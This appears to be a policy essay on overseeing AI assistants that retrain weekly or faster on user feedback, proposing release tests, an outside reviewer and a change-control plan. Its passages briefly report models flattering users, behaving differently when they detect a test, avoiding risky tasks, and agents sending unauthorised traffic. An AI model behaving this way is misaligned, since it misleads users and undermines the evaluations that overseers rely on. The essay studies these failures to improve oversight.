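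Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, as OpenAI did when it had a new model respond to users' earlier chats. They can also compare test results with a sample of what the model does after release. If the model flatters users in 10% of test conversations and 20% of real ones, the test is no longer good evidence of how it behaves in use.

An acceptance criterion can limit a frontier model's frequent faults, such as flattery, but it is poorly suited to catching rare and serious acts. A sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain no example of something that happens once in a million, so passing the criterion is weak evidence that the model would never deliberately do something harmful.

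### Too many releases to check

At the five-hour pace that Jackson and colleagues describe for Composer, a developer would release about 1,750 versions a year. In the worst case, where every candidate is bad, a test that passes 5% of bad candidates would let nearly 90 bad versions reach users. If one candidate in 20 were bad, about four would reach them. Each would be in use for only five hours, but the next version starts from its weights and may inherit the fault.

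A stricter test can make it rare for a bad version to pass. Suppose a good version completes 90% of test tasks and a bad one completes 85%. With about 1,000 fresh tasks for each candidate, the developer could set a threshold that 80% of good versions would meet. Even if every candidate were bad, only one would pass every five years on average.

Writing 1,000 new tasks every five hours would be difficult, and reusing them lets the developer fit the model to the test. With Feng and colleagues' simplest correction for reuse, a developer would need more than 100,000 tasks for a five-hour cycle, or about 4,300 for a weekly one, to keep the chance of any bad release in a year below 5%.

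Weekly releases seem better for an assistant with millions of users, but they would give up the fresh feedback that makes Cursor's short cycle useful for training. A developer could release frequent versions to volunteers and give everyone else one tested version a week. Volunteers aren't typical users, so their feedback would only partly make up for that loss.

Slower updates also delay repairs. If the latest update caused the fault, the developer can return to an earlier version at once. But if a security flaw exists in every version, users would have to wait for the next release. An assistant's developer could have an exception for urgent repairs, like the one in the Federal Reserve's guidance for banks, as long as each repair expires after a week unless it passes the full tests. Without that limit, the developer could avoid the full tests by treating every update as urgent.

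### The older rules also fail

Someone might object that frontier developers would be copying rules with serious gaps. The US bank guidance isn't enforceable by itself, the FDA may never see the results of the tests it approves, and neither the bank guidance nor the FDA's rules specifically address how a model changes its own training data.

Regulators with strong powers can still fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023 after its Swiss supervisor had expressed concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the most severe one. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after the American regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft.

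These are good reasons to change the rules before copying them. A plan for an assistant should cover feedback loops explicitly, and an outsider should see the results as well as the methods. The two disasters are also a reason to ask whether a reviewer has ever blocked anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to show that someone has used or tested its power to stop a model, or to admit that nobody has.

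### Who should have the power to say no

Some people want frontier models to need approval, as aircraft and drugs do. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed rules modelled on those of agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a scheme in detail. A developer would need the regulator's permission before training any model that uses more than a certain amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document specifying how the developer may deploy it and which safety measures must continue. The report argues that this is feasible because only a few companies can afford to build such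 models and they all build them in much the same way. The approval process would also force developers to share what they know about their models.

The same report lists five difficulties. Developers might use unapproved models internally. Regulators might be unable to write a complete list of requirements, or to find reliable experiments for each one. A computation threshold might cover safe models, and the process might slow American innovation. For a model that learns from its users, the threshold would also miss unsafe updates, because one week's retraining uses too little computation to trigger a new approval. The regulator would therefore have to control updates through the conditions of the original approval, much as the FDA does with a predetermined change control plan.

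Others look to bank supervision. Anthropic cites it as a model and has promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that access is not enough. Banks must pay their supervisors, who can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally stop a bank from doing something. They propose a team inside each AI company, paid from a fund to which all the companies contribute. The team could stop only very large training runs, the release of very capable models, and agents that operate outside a closed test environment. It could not stop an update that made a model more flattering, because flattery doesn't make a model more capable.

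For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who can stop what, who made each important decision, and how long each model took to build and to check. Comparing build time with checking time would be useful for a model that keeps learning. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. A developer releasing a new version every five hours would release about 290 in two months. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the theories behind their proposal do not establish that it would work, and that a supervisor may come to depend on the company for information and expertise.

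*From Principles to Rules* (2024) also favours close oversight under broad requirements, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level. Such a requirement could cover flattery, but it gives a reviewer no figure at which to reject an update. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, such as stress tests and safety buffers, to address risks that build up across several developers at once.

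President Trump takes the opposing view that AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The argument for this is serious, because companies know their models best, can act fastest, and lose customers if people stop trusting them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update within days without being ordered to. But customers are unlikely to punish a company for a fault they enjoy, and the users who tried that update before its launch enjoyed it.

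The FDA typically takes about five months to clear an AI device, so requiring outside approval of every version would be too slow for a model that is updated weekly. A better arrangement would combine pass marks fixed in advance, as with medical devices, with a bank-style reviewer who is present all year and has the authority to block a release.

### A change plan for an assistant

The plan below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no company or regulator has adopted it. It is for an assistant that its developer retrains weekly on users' ratings and the edits they accept.

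| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The developer may retrain on new ratings and edits, with the same rewards and the same weight for each. A new reward, or more weight for ratings, needs a full review. |
| Excluded behaviours | The assistant must not change its verdict to suit the user, encourage delusions or dependence, hide failed work, or avoid tasks to escape a bad score. |
| Comparison versions | The developer compares each candidate with the last fully reviewed version, the best version since then and the current one. |
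| Cap on accumulated change | A full review takes place every 13 weeks, or sooner if the assistant's advice differs from the reviewed version's on more than 15% of 5,000 fixed requests. |
| Sequestered tests | A separate team holds the tests, tells the training team only "pass" or "fail", and replaces the tests every 13 weeks. Good user ratings can't make up for a failure. |
| Reviewer | A named person outside the product team can block any release without proving harm. Only a committee of the board can overrule them, and it must give written reasons. |
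| User notices | Every release has a date, a version number and a plain description of what changed and what is known to be wrong. |
| Rollback triggers | The developer returns to the reviewed version within 24 hours if the assistant flatters users in more than 12% of sampled real conversations, or if the reviewer orders it. |

The flattery test could use 10,000 pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's opinion. Suppose the reviewed version changes its verdict to suit the user in 10% of pairs, and a rate of 12% would be unacceptable. A candidate passes if it changes its verdict to suit the user in no more than 1,050 pairs. A candidate with the same 10% rate as the reviewed version has about a 95% chance of passing, and one with a 12% rate has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance.

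The test has to be this strict because the developer will reuse the pairs for 13 weeks and can learn a little from each result. Depending on those results, it could submit any of 8,191 (2¹³ − 1) different updates. Even allowing for all of them, the chance that an unacceptable version passes during the 13 weeks is below 2%.

The cap is needed because the assistant can change in ways the tests weren't designed to catch. Composer, which had a habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, might have passed tests for flattery and correct code. But comparing it with the reviewed version on the same 5,000 requests would have shown many more questions and fewer edits.

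Software would make most of the judgments about whether two pieces of advice differ in substance, and experts would check a sample. The software could share the assistant's faults. The overall rate can also hide harm to a small group, so the plan would need separate tests with conversations in which the user shows signs of a mental health crisis.

### Would the plan have stopped the April 2025 update?

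The clause on permitted changes would have sent the GPT-4o update to a full review, because the update added a new reward. Reviewers without a test for flattery might still have agreed with OpenAI that the reward was often useful, and approved the update.

The excluded behaviours and the sequestered tests would have been the best protection, because they would have added the test for flattery that OpenAI lacked. Since users noticed the flattery within days, a test with thousands of pairs would probably have detected it too. The pairs would have needed to include long conversations and users with stored memories, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

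Testing the changes together would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI's pre-launch tests of the combined model didn't cover the behaviour that had changed.

The rule that good ratings can't make up for a failure would also have mattered. A reviewer with the power to block the release could have given more weight to the expert testers' unease. But according to OpenAI, that unease was vague, and a cautious reviewer might not have blocked a popular update because of it.

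The comparison versions would have helped more after the launch than before it, because the rollback reduced the flattery but didn't remove it. If OpenAI had kept a sound earlier version as the fallback, users would have got a better model back, though perhaps one that was worse at maths and coding.

User notices would not have stopped the update, but they might have helped people understand sooner why ChatGPT had begun to praise so much. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The rollback trigger might have reversed it a day or two sooner.

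The plan would probably have stopped the update, but mainly because it includes a test for flattery, an easy test to add now that this failure is well known. The next harmful habit may be one that nobody has listed, and the plan's only protections against such a habit are the cap on accumulated change and a reviewer who can act on a suspicion.

### The White House Accord

The most immediate opportunity to put such a plan into practice in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. According to Mascellino, the accord creates no new regulatory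 requirements, though its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The deadlines do not cover the auditors' work itself.

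A company could put a change plan into its January standards without waiting for a law. Its internal team could run the tests, its auditor could check that the team had run them, and its board committee could hear disputes about a blocked release.

Companies are not obliged to include flattery, though. The commitment, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is to monitor capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to prevent unintended hacking. The word "like" leaves room for other risks, and flattery is arguably a failure of alignment.

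The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended". An auditor can report that a company skipped its flattery test, but may have nothing to report if the company never had one. The companies do not promise that an auditor can block a release. Cursor, which has described one of the fastest release cycles, did not sign.

The signatories disagree about how much the Accord settles. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The government can still press the companies in private. In October its AI task force told them to report incidents of models going rogue (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but a company could easily decide that an overly agreeable assistant doesn't count.

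Pre-release government review, another American arrangement, suits frequent updates even less. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June executive order under which developers are to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and the government gets no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A developer that retrained every week would have about four newer versions ready before a 30-day review of the first one ended.

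### The Paris Call

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or the United States.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, which could support the plan's user notices. They also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a developer could decide that a weekly update doesn't need any. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

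The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. If Britain, France or Canada adopted a standard for updates to assistants, the signatories would already have promised to follow it. So far the promise has little effect on updates because no one has written such a standard.

### Banks and hospitals as customers

Customers can sometimes require suppliers to provide information that governments only request. Under the US guidance, a bank that validates a supplier's model should learn how the supplier designed it, what data it used and how well the model performs. If the supplier customises the model, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. These checks would also be useful for an assistant that learns from its users, but the guidance excludes generative AI, so American banks decide for themselves whether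 to apply them.

From next May, Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, will generally expect banks to validate a supplier's updates before using them. A bank whose assistant changed every week would therefore need advance warning, the developer's test results, and the right to stay on the old version until it had finished its own checks. This will give Canadian banks more reason to ask for such terms, and British banks with approved capital models have a similar reason.

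Unlike the developer, a bank knows exactly what its own staff and customers use the assistant for, so it can also test each version on a few thousand of its own questions. Twenty banks that use the same assistant could share the cost of a wider check, since US guidance allows validation by outside experts.

A medical device maker that built an authorised product on a frontier model would be in an even stronger position. A significant change to the underlying model could also be a significant change to the device, and releasing that change outside an authorised plan would be unlawful. The maker would have to insist on a fixed version of the model, or on an agreement that the developer's updates stay within the maker's plan. A hospital that buys a general assistant for office work can't point to such a rule, so it has to negotiate for the same terms. A large hospital group may get them, but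 a rural hospital probably won't.

The developer could satisfy all these customers by keeping a stable version for them and continuing to retrain the consumer version every week. That would protect a bank's mortgage advice, but not people who use an assistant at home for advice about their own lives. They have no contract to negotiate and no supervisor asking questions on their behalf. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT went to consumers like these.
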